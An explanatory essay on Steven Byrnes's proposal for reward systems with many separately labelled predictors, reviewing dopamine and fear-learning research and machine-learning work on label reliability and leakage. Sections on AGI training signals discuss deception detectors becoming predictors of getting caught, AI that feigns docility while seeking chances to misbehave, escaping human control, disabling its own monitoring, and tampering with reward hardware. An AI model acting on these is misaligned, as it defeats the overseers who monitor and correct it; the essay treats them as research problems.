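Letting the predictions of learned heads affect the reward has an evolutionary benefit, because the reward can then respond to threats that a person knows about but cannot see. A circuit can detect a large spider in view but has no direct way to detect one behind the sofa. If only visible spiders counted, a person could stop the negative reward by closing their eyes. Marblestone points to songbirds as a well-studied case in which reward depends on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. A head that predicted this signal would be accurate about the match even if the older bird had sung badly.

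It is unclear how much of the approval circuit exists. Byrnes is confident about the person-detectors and the learning of heads, feels "pretty good" about the borrowing of heads to represent other people's feelings, and calls the specific circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He used to think that the approval of people one admires matters most, but now thinks it is the approval of people with whom the stakes feel high. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy neurons. He suggests looking for the flag by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outgoing connections. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he asks for experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring, to support what he calls "armchair hypothesizing". The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still calls the theory a sketch in its title. Marblestone,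 who is sympathetic to the theory, writes that its details are far from validated.

The conclusion about labels depends on only part of the account of the circuit. Any signal that tracks what someone else thinks must get its information from learned parts of the brain, unless a sensor can detect an outward sign of those thoughts. Byrnes raises that possibility for rats, which free trapped companions they feel friendly towards. He suggests that a happy rat might squeak in a particular way, and that other rats might find the squeak innately rewarding. If people react to smiles in the same way, part of the approval signal does come from a sensor, but the accurate label for that part would be "smile" rather than "approval".

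### Training signals for an artificial agent

Byrnes's 2022 series proposes three kinds of heads for an AGI, other than those that predict cortisol or goosebumps, which an AGI doesn't need. The series leaves open how well anyone could train these three kinds.

Some heads would be for safety. They would judge whether a plan is helpful, deceives or manipulates anyone, tampers with the AGI's own code or learning process, gets somebody hurt, follows human norms, or has a low impact. Byrnes thinks the helpfulness head might cover everything else on the list, but he would like separate readings so that programmers could change their relative weights.

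No sensor detects dishonesty, so people would have to supply the ground truth. Byrnes suggests having the AGI watch YouTube videos while people label the moments when one person deceives another. Before deployment, the programmers would remove the labels and freeze the heads, perhaps returning to the videos occasionally as the AGI's concepts changed. But a head that learned from these videos would respond to deception by anyone. Byrnes would welcome an AGI that dislikes being deceptive itself, but he would want to switch off one that dislikes deception by people before it escaped human control. He calls this the first-person problem and doesn't know how to solve it. His ideas include finding out how the AGI represents itself and using that to change its thoughts, and studying human social instincts, which somehow turn "all my friends are wearing green lipstick" into "I want to wear green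 lipstick".

The alternative is to label the AGI's own actions, which means letting it take actions that may be dangerous. The labels would also cover only the lies that somebody notices. An honesty head trained on them could become an accurate predictor of getting caught, whereas a nerve responds to an injury whether or not anyone is watching. *Reward Function Design* (2025) treats this as a general fault of what Byrnes calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He believes that they eventually produce an AI that pretends to be docile while looking for chances to misbehave.

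Byrnes's main example of the alternative is human social instincts, whose reward depends partly on what a person is thinking. Someone who is sure that a small betrayal will never be discovered may still feel bad at the thought of it, although Byrnes allows that the feeling may be weak. The learned inputs that make the approval label unreliable therefore also let the signal respond to conduct that nobody else can see. A designer who restricted an AGI to signals as reliably labeled as pain would lose this advantage.

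Byrnes's second group of heads would predict whether a plan will accomplish the job itself, such as reducing global warming, producing a better solar panel or making the AGI's supervisor fabulously rich. He isn't sure an AGI needs them, since one that wanted to be helpful would work on whatever its supervisor was working on. Ground truth is sometimes easy to get, because a laboratory can measure a panel's output. The supervisor's bank balance is just as easy to check, but fraud can raise it too. A plan's effect on the climate might take decades to show. In all three cases the result arrives after the agent has acted on the prediction, so it won't correct the heads if the programmers have already frozen them.

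The remaining heads would exist only for interpretability. Byrnes suggests 30,000 of them, one for each word in the dictionary, to show whether a plan has something to do with, for example, aardvarks. He hopes they would add only about one per cent to the computation but says he doesn't know, and small heads may not be very accurate. He thinks the brain's valence head is far more accurate than its salivation head because it has orders of magnitude more neurons.

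Ground truth should be easier to find for most of these heads than for honesty. People agree about whether a video is about dogs, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the AGI is taking part. But like any monitoring-only head, the dog head doesn't show whether a plan is attractive because of dogs.

### Sugar and human flourishing

One reader of the series objected that a Steering Subsystem without a model of the world can have only crude targets. It can reward an agent for eating sugar, which a simple circuit can detect, but nobody knows which part of an AGI's learned model corresponds to human flourishing.

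Byrnes replied with a method he called lousy but said had more than zero chance of working. People would label videos second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and any moment when somebody said "human flourishing". The head would probably become linked most strongly to the AGI's concept of human flourishing, and more weakly to related ones such as happiness, love and wisdom. The programmers would then reward the AGI according to how strongly its thoughts activated the head.

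This answers part of the objection, because training finds something that matches the labels without anyone having to locate the concept. But the head may not have found human flourishing, since scenes of cheerful people or talk about the good life might match the same labels. Sensors for pain and sweetness keep supplying a signal in new situations, whereas the videos provide no answer for a situation unlike any that people labelled. The reader made a similar point, that a more intelligent AGI might generalise the concept wrongly and nobody would be able to tell, and Byrnes agreed. He had already written that relentlessly pursuing a fixed concept of human flourishing might lead an AGI to stop society from ever changing, or to replace people with an endless game of The Sims.

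The reader preferred to define notions such as agency and consciousness mathematically and build the definitions into the Steering Subsystem, so that they would hold whatever the AGI learned. Byrnes said this sounded lovely, but he had no idea how anyone would write the code.

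## Evidence that brains keep separate predictions

Byrnes came to think his 2021 scheme was practical partly because he had concluded that the brain works in much the same way. If he is right, different parts of the brain should learn from different signals, and their predictions should stay distinct. The brain should also be able to act on one prediction when it conflicts with the overall value. No single experiment has tested all of this, and most experiments that test part of it used rodents.

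Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release in many brain regions. Its main target is the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. In the standard account, dopamine neurons signal the error in TD learning, so they fire more when things turn out better than predicted and less when they turn out worse. A critic needs a separate error of this kind for each of its heads.

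### Learning to expect a shock

In fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone just before a shock and soon fears the tone alone. This learning depends on changes to connections in the amygdala. Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues (2010), in *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray*, found evidence that the shock signal behind those changes comes from the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem region involved in pain and defence. Neurons in both regions respond less to a shock that the animal expects. This suggests that they signal a prediction error, which shrinks as the prediction improves, because a signal of pain alone would stay the same size.

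*Placing prediction into the fear circuit* (McNally, Johansen and Blair, 2011) links this circuit to the error term in models of learning and argues that the circuit controls whether and how much fear learning occurs. Later work from Johansen's laboratory found that when an animal expects a shock, feedback from that expectation reduces the amygdala's response to the shock and blocks further learning.

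This is close to Byrnes's flinch circuit, with a hardwired region supplying the signal and a learned one predicting it. But it involves only one signal, and that signal may train more than one predictor. The feedback acts very early in the pain pathway, and Johansen suggests in Neuroscience News' *The Power of Expectation Can Restrain Hyper-Emotional Memories in the Brain* that the nervous system can broadcast the error from there to many areas.

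### Dopamine that responds to threats

Mice have a second teaching signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports that dopamine there tracks how new and intense a stimulus is, not how rewarding. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019), by two members of the same team, compares this signal with dopamine in the ventral striatum, the region that best fits the standard account. Their laboratory measured both through optical fibres while mice received water, puffs of air and other stimuli.

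| Event | Dopamine activity in the ventral striatum | Dopamine activity in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| A larger drop of water | Rises further | Hardly changes |
| A puff of air | Falls | Rises with the strength of the puff |
| A bitter taste | Falls | No response |
| Expected water fails to come | Falls | No response |
| A loud sound | No notable response | Rises with loudness |
| A new odour | No response until the mouse learns what it predicts | Rises from the first exposure |

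The team also tested what the signal does by letting mice choose between two sources of water and making one worse with an air puff, a bitter taste or less water. Normal mice learned to avoid the worse side in each case. After a toxin had destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, mice no longer avoided the air puff but still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller drink. In another test, the team used a laser to activate dopamine neurons while mice drank from one side. Mice were drawn to that side when the laser activated neurons that supply the ventral striatum, and avoided it when the laser activated those that supply the tail.

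Removing one teaching signal eliminated one kind of learning and left the others intact. This is better evidence for separate learning than the recordings alone, because regions can differ in activity even if they all serve one overall value.

The signal is harder to label. "Bad" is wrong because the signal does not respond to a bitter taste, and so is "pain", because a harmless new odour triggers it. The laboratory had earlier seen these neurons respond to water, but the response shrank when a masking sound covered the noise of the delivery, so an observer who labelled the signal "water" would mostly have been detecting that noise.

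Watabe-Uchida and Uchida call this signal a threat prediction error, although it differs from the error in TD learning in two ways. It responds strongly to a new stimulus before the mouse has learned whether anything good or bad follows. It also doesn't fall below its resting level when an expected air puff fails to come, so nothing actively weakens the prediction. They think both differences are sensible adaptations, because one mistaken approach to a predator can be fatal. A predictor with this learning rule would keep predicting danger for some time after the danger had passed, so its output would be correctly labeled as a threat prediction but too high.

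### A monster between the mouse and the water

In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) made thirsty mice choose between water and safety. Each mouse started in a shelter at one end of a 90-centimetre box, with a water spout 40 centimetres from the shelter door. Some sessions added a threat that caused no pain. When the mouse came more than 30 centimetres out of the shelter, a dinosaur mask at the far end of the box lunged back and forth and a loudspeaker played monster noises at 120 decibels until the mouse returned to the shelter.

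All 24 mice in the first experiment crossed the line on the first trial, and most fled without drinking. During the first day they turned back earlier and earlier, often before the mask moved. Over later sessions they drank more often but still hurried home faster than in sessions without the mask. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues infer that the mice still predicted the threat but had learned to drink despite it. An observer with only a single value for the trip could have learned that it had become worthwhile, but not whether the mice still predicted the threat.

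Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but did not respond to water in sessions without the monster. In a neighbouring part of the striatum, dopamine responded mainly to water. Among the 19 mice with recordings from the tail, those with larger responses to the charge avoided the monster more often (a correlation of 0.69). The team destroyed the dopamine supply to the tail in six other mice. These mice reached the water from the first trial with the monster, and did as well as untreated mice in sessions without it. They still ran home quickly, so they had evidently noticed the monster. Conversely, a drug that raised dopamine in the tail made mice avoid a three-centimetre toy dinosaur that most untreated mice ignored.

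The tail contains two types of neuron with opposite effects, called D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. Mice without D1 neurons there avoided the monster less. Mice without D2 neurons there behaved normally on the first day but failed to improve on the following days. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that D1 neurons may preserve the estimate of the threat while D2 neurons let the animal act in spite of it. If so, an observer who read only the D1 neurons would know how threatening the mouse found the monster, but not how much the threat still affected its choice.

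The team concludes that striatal dopamine represents threat and value on two separate axes, but leaves open how they interact. The brain might convert threat into value before choosing, weigh both when choosing, or let the tail of the striatum block the search for water. In the first case, the threat signal would already be part of a single number when the animal decided.

Other groups have found similar effects. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) reported at a conference that dopamine neurons supplying the tail encoded an aversive prediction error during fear learning, and that animals needed these neurons to acquire the fear. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat memories* (2025) cites an experiment in which inhibiting the dopamine supply to the tail reduced fear of sounds.

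But dopamine in the tail also seems to have a role unrelated to threat. According to *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), it strengthens the link between a situation and the action an animal takes in it, whatever the action's value. The researchers saw responses to threats in the same mice, but stimulating dopamine release there reinforced actions and had no detectable aversive effect, even at higher power than the reinforcement required. This conflicts with the earlier result that mice avoid such stimulation. One possible explanation is that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons supply the tail, one for threats and one for movements. An optical fibre that collected light from both would then record a mixture of the two signals.

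### The salt experiment

Threats and rewards differ so much that separate systems for them may not be surprising. Byrnes's theory also needs separate predictions for more similar things, such as food, water and salt. The best-known behavioural evidence is a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge, often called the Dead Sea salt experiment.

In one experiment, rats learned that one lever appeared before a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and another before a squirt of extremely unpleasant salt water. The rats then received two drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, they approached it at once, before tasting salt in this state.

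An ordinary TD critic can't explain this. It would have stored a low value for the salt lever, and could have raised that value only after the rat tasted salt and found it pleasant. In Byrnes's model, the valence head still predicts something bad when the lever appears, but another head predicts a salty taste. The Steering Subsystem detects that the body lacks salt and uses the second prediction to override the valence. The experiment shows that some prediction of saltiness can overrule a stored overall value, but not that the prediction comes from a dedicated head, because a rat that remembered what followed the lever could behave the same way.

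### Reward Bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a mechanism that needs no such memory of what follows what. The brain learns a separate value for each type of reward by the TD rule set out earlier, one head per type. Only afterwards does it combine them:

V(x) = m_food V_food(x) + m_water V_water(x) + m_salt V_salt(x) + …

Here x is the animal's situation, and V_food(x) is the food it can expect from there on, with later food discounted. The weight m_food reflects the animal's current hunger. As long as the weights stay constant, the sum equals an ordinary critic's value, as it does in SAC-D. When the weights change, the sum changes with them, without any new learning.

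Suppose, using made-up numbers, that V_salt is 1 at the salt lever. A rat with too much salt in its body might have a weight of −1, so the lever is worth −1. If the drugs raise the weight to 1, the lever is immediately worth 1. An ordinary critic with a learning rate of 0.5 would still have −1 stored, and would reach 0 after the first pleasant taste and 0.5 after the second. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus could set each weight from the gap between the body's ideal level of something and its current level, which would work even for an animal that had never been short of it before.

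An earlier model also learned separate values but applied the weights to the rewards during learning. Its values therefore reflect the needs the animal had then, so the model would fail the salt test, as an ordinary critic does.

Needs may affect learning as well as choice. In one experiment, animals were trained while full on a cue that predicted food, and later showed no dopamine response to it, as if they had never learned the connection. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues also multiply each error by its weight. In their equations, each learning step is then proportional to the square of the weight, so an animal half as hungry learns about food a quarter as fast. An animal with a salt weight of zero would learn nothing about salt. The rats in the salt experiment could still learn because they disliked the salt, which made the weight negative and its square positive. But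 a head trained this way could be badly out of date about anything the animal hadn't recently needed.

The model also fits dopamine recordings from rats that pressed levers for food or sugar. After the rats ate their fill of one, its lever produced a smaller dopamine response on the first trial. An ordinary critic can't explain that either. But the team adjusted the weights to fit these data, so the model's match to the size of the drop is weaker evidence than the drop's appearance on the first trial.

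Two older ideas can explain the instant changes without a separate predictor for each reward. One is planning, in which the rat uses a model of the world to foresee the salt and evaluates it afresh. The other is the successor representation, which stores how often each situation leads to every other and can be combined with any set of rewards. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of object, the successor representation performed about as well as Reward Bases but had to store 1,296 numbers instead of 108. It can also handle a reward that nobody anticipated, while Reward Bases can only reweight the types it started with. Millidge and colleagues argue that something simpler than either must exist, because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust to hunger and thirst. They don't deny that mammals plan as well.

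### Nineteen neurons in one monkey

Reward Bases implies that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some types of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published study that could test this. In that study, Lak and colleagues recorded from 19 dopamine neurons while showing a monkey five pictures, each followed 1.5 seconds later by a particular amount of banana or juice. The monkey's two favourite outcomes were the largest portion of banana and the largest drink of juice.

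Across neurons, the correlation between responses to these two favourites was close to zero and slightly negative. If every neuron signalled the same overall error, neurons that responded strongly to one favourite should also have responded strongly to the other. The team randomly mixed up the banana and juice trials 1,000 times, and the correlation was higher every time. One neuron fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for the monkey's second-favourite outcome, the large portion of banana. This fits a neuron that signals errors about liquid, since a banana provides less liquid than the average reward in the experiment.

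Seven of the 19 neurons responded to value in a way that depended significantly on the type of reward. Chance alone would produce about one at the threshold Millidge and colleagues used, and none of 1,000 random reshuffles produced as many as seven. The neurons' preferences were also stable from the first half of a session to the second. The effect is real in these data, but they cover only 19 neurons from one animal, and the team calls its test preliminary.

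Most of the neurons carried a mixture of the two errors. The team simulated a network with such mixed neurons and random connections, and it still learned the correct values for banana and juice. The brain could therefore keep separate predictions even if no single neuron represents only juice. Unlike the designer of an artificial critic, a researcher studying a monkey would have to reconstruct the juice prediction from many neurons that also carry other signals.

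### Differences in input instead of reward

In 2024, Lee, Sagiv, Engelhard, Witten and Daw proposed another explanation for why dopamine neurons differ, the feature-specific prediction-error model. In this model, the brain learns only one overall value, and the dopamine neurons together signal the ordinary prediction error. Individual dopamine neurons differ because each receives input from only some of the striatum's neurons, and those represent the value of only some features of the situation.

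Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a monkey values a picture at 0.9, 0.6 for its colour and 0.3 for its shape. A dopamine neuron that receives the colour's share will respond more strongly to the picture than one that receives the shape's share. A researcher might conclude that the two neurons predict different rewards, even though both help to learn the same total. Reading the two shares would show which features made the picture attractive, but not whether the monkey wanted food or drink.

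Some recordings fit this account. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine neurons projecting to one part of the striatum respond to particular visual features. The same part of the striatum receives direct input from the visual cortex and responds to visual stimuli before any training, as the model predicts. The visual signals could also come from elsewhere, such as the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain.

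Millidge and colleagues tested whether their monkey's neurons were simply responding to particular pictures. A statistical model with a separate response for each of the five pictures explained the firing less parsimoniously than one based on value and reward type. This is evidence against a simple response to pictures, but it doesn't rule out the feature-specific model. If the juice pictures shared a feature, a neuron that received the value of that feature would look like a juice neuron. Swapping which pictures predicted banana and which predicted juice would separate the two explanations, because a juice neuron should switch to the new juice pictures, while a feature neuron should keep responding to the old ones.

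### The case for a common currency

According to the common-currency view, which Levy and Glimcher defended in 2012, a monkey's brain compares different goods, such as banana and juice, by converting them to a single scale. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, describe the dopamine signal in these terms, as the gap between expected and received value after the brain has combined a reward's type, amount, probability and delay.

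The banana-and-juice recordings support this view too. Lak and colleagues had collected them, along with recordings from 77 neurons in two monkeys that worked for different juices and levels of risk, to show that dopamine neurons encode subjective value. Even in the later analysis, all 19 neurons responded more to outcomes the monkey valued more, and the differences in their responses to banana and juice came on top of this shared signal.

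Dopamine neurons can respond very similarly in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain where most of the classic recordings were made. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report that in their laboratory's work in mice, each neuron's response to reward there was a scaled copy of the others'. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes the reward error as "rather stereotyped", with only one number varying from neuron to neuron. Dopamine responses to reward and safety can also overlap. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025) reports that dopamine rises in the same regions when an animal avoids something bad more successfully than it expected and when it gets an unexpectedly good reward.

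These findings would refute a theory in which the brain had separate predictions and no total. Byrnes's theory has a valence head, and Reward Bases adds its values together, so both predict a common currency somewhere. But the findings also mean that much of what researchers know about dopamine isn't evidence about separate heads. The uniformity may also be partly due to the experiments, because a researcher who offers only water can't distinguish neurons for food from neurons for water.

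Changing a reward's flavour is a more direct test. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed either the number of drops that rats expected or their flavour. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fired more in response to both extra drops and a new flavour. An error about value alone shouldn't respond to a change designed to leave the value as it was. But if the neurons fire at any unexpected flavour, an observer can't tell from the firing which flavour the rat had expected. The result is therefore evidence that the brain predicts more than a single value, but not that it has a labelled head.

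### From several signals to thousands

Researchers have good evidence that brains use several teaching signals in several places. A pain signal trains the amygdala, a threat signal acts in the tail of the striatum, and a general reward signal acts in the ventral striatum. There is less evidence for separate food and water signals, though it doesn't come only from the monkey. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which different groups of dopamine neurons became more active after food or water entered the stomach, and another in which partly separate groups responded to food and to social rewards. Of all this work, the second study comes closest to showing the approval signal that Byrnes hypothesised.

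His guess of hundreds or thousands of predictors goes far beyond this. Watabe-Uchida, Uchida and their colleagues traced the inputs to eight groups of dopamine neurons in the mouse brain, each with a different target. The group supplying the tail of the striatum had distinctive inputs, while those of the other seven were more alike. The striatum has room for many compartments, since one dopamine neuron's axon fills on average only 2.7 per cent of the striatum on its side of the brain. But Watabe-Uchida and Uchida say that nobody knows how many compartments there are, or whether they have sharp boundaries.

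Not every difference between brain regions is evidence of a separate prediction. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* (2022) describes dopamine in a lower part of the ventral striatum that responds to both unpleasant events and rewards, so it probably signals importance instead of harm. Regions can also specialise in tasks other than predicting an innate signal, such as timing actions. *A Selective Cortico‐Limbic Network Organizes Behavior During Reward Seeking Under Threat* (Sierra, Ramirez-Lugo and colleagues, 2026) reports that several regions play different roles when an animal seeks a reward in the face of danger. For example, part of the amygdala supports avoidance, while two areas of cortex affect how the animal assesses risk and times its actions.

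The closest known match to a critic with many heads is in the fruit fly. Its mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours, is divided into compartments that each receive their own dopamine signals for things such as sugar, water or punishment. One nerve fibre carries information about an odour through several compartments in turn, and each can learn from it separately. At least three kinds of reward have their own signals among about 100 dopamine neurons. Millidge and colleagues think it plausible that mammals represent more kinds, because they have orders of magnitude more dopamine neurons, and suggest proteins, carbohydrates, salt, sex and social rewards as candidates. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021) also describes a resemblance between the fly's compartments and the varied dopamine signals of mammals. None of these experiments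 looked for heads that predict goosebumps or cortisol, which account for many of the predictors in Byrnes's estimate. Dopamine recordings might miss such heads anyway, because in his theory each one can learn from its own signal.

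## What a predictor's output means after learning

Labeling a head "food" can mean three things: that the food signal trained it, that its output tracks the food that is actually coming in situations like those it learned from, or that its output will keep doing so in situations the agent has never met. Only the first is true by construction. The second depends on how well the head has learned, and the third on which features of the familiar situations it came to rely on. An overseer needs the labels most for new plans, where they are least certain.

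### Cake and parties

Suppose a child gets cake at every party and never anywhere else, and has a simple food head with one weight for cake and one for parties. The head's output is the sum of the weights for whatever is present. Both weights start at zero, and a slice of cake counts as 1. At the first party the output is 0, so the error is 1. Since cake and party were both present, the learning algorithm raises both weights by the same amount, say 0.25. Each weight is 0.375 after the second party and about 0.44 after the third, and both eventually settle at 0.5.

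The head now predicts correctly for parties with cake. But at a party without cake it predicts 0.5 even though no food is coming, and for a slice of cake on the kitchen table it predicts only half of what it should.

What the head learns also depends on the order of events. If a child had eaten cake at home before going to any party, the weight for cake would already be 1. The head would then make no error at parties, so the weight for parties would not rise. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". The first cue that predicts a signal well keeps the credit, even if another cue would predict it equally well, and loses it only to a better one. He thinks this is related to blocking, in which an animal that already expects a shock when it sees a light learns little about a tone that the experimenter adds later.

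| What the child met first | Party with cake | Party without cake | Cake at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake and parties together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cake at home | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parties with other food | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three heads in the table learned from the same signal and are exactly right about a party with cake, so testing them only on that case wouldn't distinguish them. More varied experience would correct them. After enough parties with cake and enough with no food, the weights settle at 1 for cake and 0 for parties, whatever the child met first. An honesty head that learns only from lies somebody noticed has the same problem, but it can't get the varied experience it needs, because lying and getting caught always go together in its training.

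The even split is specific to this example. If the child's brain represented parties twice as strongly as cake, perhaps because parties are loud, the party would account for 0.8 of the prediction and the cake for 0.2.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. An output of 0.5 at a party without cake is wrong as a forecast but right as an account of what makes the party attractive, because the 0.5 counts toward the agent's total and comes from past food. Byrnes's main claim for the design is about attraction, so a head that forecasts poorly can still do the job he had in mind. But "food" then describes the head's history, and an overseer who takes it to mean that the agent expects to eat will wrongly assume that the plan includes a meal.

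Byrnes calls the process that links learned concepts to innate signals "credit assignment". As a first approximation, he says, the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the signal arrives. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to feel good about his hard work, or about the underwear he had on. Byrnes also imagines being punched in the back while walking down the street thinking about last night's television. If his pain predictor learned at that instant, thinking of the programme would make him expect back pain. He believes the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the punch before the predictor learns, though a trace of the wrong association may remain.

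### Keeping the wrong cues out

A designer who knows that some cues are irrelevant can withhold them from the head. Rats' brains seem to restrict cues in a similar way. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but not the other way round. Byrnes suggests that the rat's nausea head receives information about tastes but not about sights and sounds, and that its freezing head receives information about sights and sounds but not about tastes. A nausea head wired this way can't learn to predict nausea from a bell, however often the bell rings before bad food.

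The nausea head's timing is also specialised. A rat that feels sick becomes averse to what it tasted a few hours earlier, not a few seconds or a few days earlier. A few hours is about how long bad food takes to act. Byrnes cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) on taste neurons that stay in a chemically marked state for several hours after they fire. Credit for the nausea can then go to the marked neurons instead of to whatever the rat is tasting when it gets sick.

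Restricting a head's inputs also speeds up learning, because the head has fewer candidates to rule out. But it can cause errors. If a rat catches a stomach infection after an ordinary meal, a head with access only to tastes will wrongly learn to predict illness from the taste of that meal. The designer's choice of inputs determines which mistakes the head can make, and the designer has to hope these are less harmful than the mistakes the restriction prevents.

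The method suits signals with a short list of likely causes. Nobody could write such a list for deception, since almost anything an AGI knows might be relevant to whether a plan deceives someone. In a large network, the available inputs are also usually learned features rather than separate senses, and a feature that looks like "taste" may carry information about other things.

### What the agent has only heard about

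Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. On his account, his world-model has learned what the drug does, but his predictors for innate signals have not, because they learn strongly from signals that arrive and hardly at all from secondhand information. Reading about cocaine doesn't produce the feeling, so people become addicted after using it and not after reading about it.

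An overseer who could read Byrnes's scorecard while he considered the drug would see nothing remarkable, although Byrnes himself could explain what would probably happen if he took it. The scorecard would correctly show that the idea doesn't attract him, but it would be badly wrong about the consequences. Similarly, an AGI might have read enough to know that a plan would cause a famine, while its head for harm to people stayed near zero because no signal had ever arrived in a comparable situation. The head might still respond if the AGI thought the plan through as far as somebody starving, but this isn't guaranteed. The problem is worst for monitoring-only heads, because their outputs are useful only as forecasts.

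Simulations or labelled examples can supply the missing experience for dangers that somebody has thought of. However, Byrnes doesn't want an agent's predictors to become perfectly accurate. If they did, they would also give a high value to plans for triggering the signals directly by tampering with the hardware that produces them.

### Two faulty heads on a lunar lander

Some wrong readings come from faulty predictors. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the predictors for crashing and landing were faulty, while most of the others made predictions that matched what happened.

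The reward for crashing is never positive, so a correct crash head never outputs a positive value. But once the agent had learned to land, its crash predictions drifted above and below zero. Taken literally, a positive prediction would mean that the agent expected a crash to bring positive reward. The problem was worst when the agent could train on only 20,000 stored steps of experience instead of the usual million. A likely reason is that a small store contains few crashes once the agent has stopped crashing, so the head has little data to correct its predictions.

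The team repaired the head by building in what they knew about its sign. They put a ceiling of zero on its training target:

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γQ_crash(s′, a′))

Without the min, this is the ordinary target for one head. The min caps the target, which stops a false positive at one moment from spreading to earlier moments. A second constraint penalized any positive output. With both constraints, the predictions stayed negative. The agent landed no better than before, but its crash predictions made sense.

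A sign constraint rules out only predictions whose sign the signal can never have. A crash head could still predict −1 when the true value is −50. The constraint can't be applied to signals that can be positive or negative, such as approval.

The landing head had a fault that the sign couldn't reveal. The team found it by comparing each head's predictions with its returns, the discounted sums of the signals that actually arrived. The landing predictions were good for most of the flight, but after touchdown they stayed flat while the true return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after the spacecraft comes to rest before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. If the reward is 100 and arrives in 25 steps, then with the team's discount factor of 0.99, the true return starts at about 78 and climbs to 100. A head with constant input can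 only produce constant output, like the one in Byrnes's worm on the unchanging seabed.

To fix this, MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counts the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving. To measure its effect, they recorded 2,000 flights and trained two landing predictors on them, one with the new input and one without. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings. The new input cut the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.521 to 0.996.

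The most direct way to test a head's label is to compare the head's predictions with returns, which engineers can do for any head whose signal keeps arriving. The comparison covers only what the agent did, so testing a head that assumes a different policy would require returns from that policy. The test also requires the event to happen. Simulated crashes are harmless, but nobody would want to let an AGI disable its own monitoring to find out whether the relevant head had predicted it.

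### Information that leaks into a labelled output

SAC-D's heads share most of a network, and research on another kind of labelled output suggests how sharing can affect what the outputs mean. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied image classifiers that work in two stages. From a knee X-ray, the first stage estimates concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs. The second estimates arthritis severity from those concepts alone. A doctor can see which concepts led to an estimate and correct any that are wrong. Designers can train the two stages independently, train the second on the outputs of the finished first stage (sequential training), or train both together (joint training).

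If the concepts were a bottleneck, a model that uses only one learned concept should do no better than a model given only that concept's true value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this for each of ten knee concepts. For one of them, predicting severity from the true value gave an error of 0.80. Using the learned concept instead gave 0.79 with independent training and 0.75 with sequential training. Joint training gave 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. The jointly trained output was named after one concept but carried a great deal of other information about the knee, which researchers call leakage.

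Leakage can make it dangerous for people to correct a model's concept outputs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Joint training may encode signs of spread in the output labelled "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would also overwrite that information, changing the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

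Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of bird photographs affected the output for each concept. The output for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the output for leg colour didn't respond to the leg, even in models with independent training. They warn that the mapping methods may not suit this kind of model, but the result fits the cake example. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in the bird dataset, so a network that recognises the species from the rest of the bird can get the leg colour right without using the leg.

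Joint training encourages leakage because anything that helps the second stage improves the overall result. SAC-D doesn't have this problem, because its second stage is a fixed sum with no learned parameters. Its predictors are therefore more like concepts that a network learns before anyone has chosen the final task, which Margeloiu and colleagues found much less prone to leakage.

A predictor's output can carry information about things it wasn't trained to predict. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits, so the right answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. It was right 69 per cent of the time, although correct outputs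 would have given it no useful information and guessing would have been right half the time.

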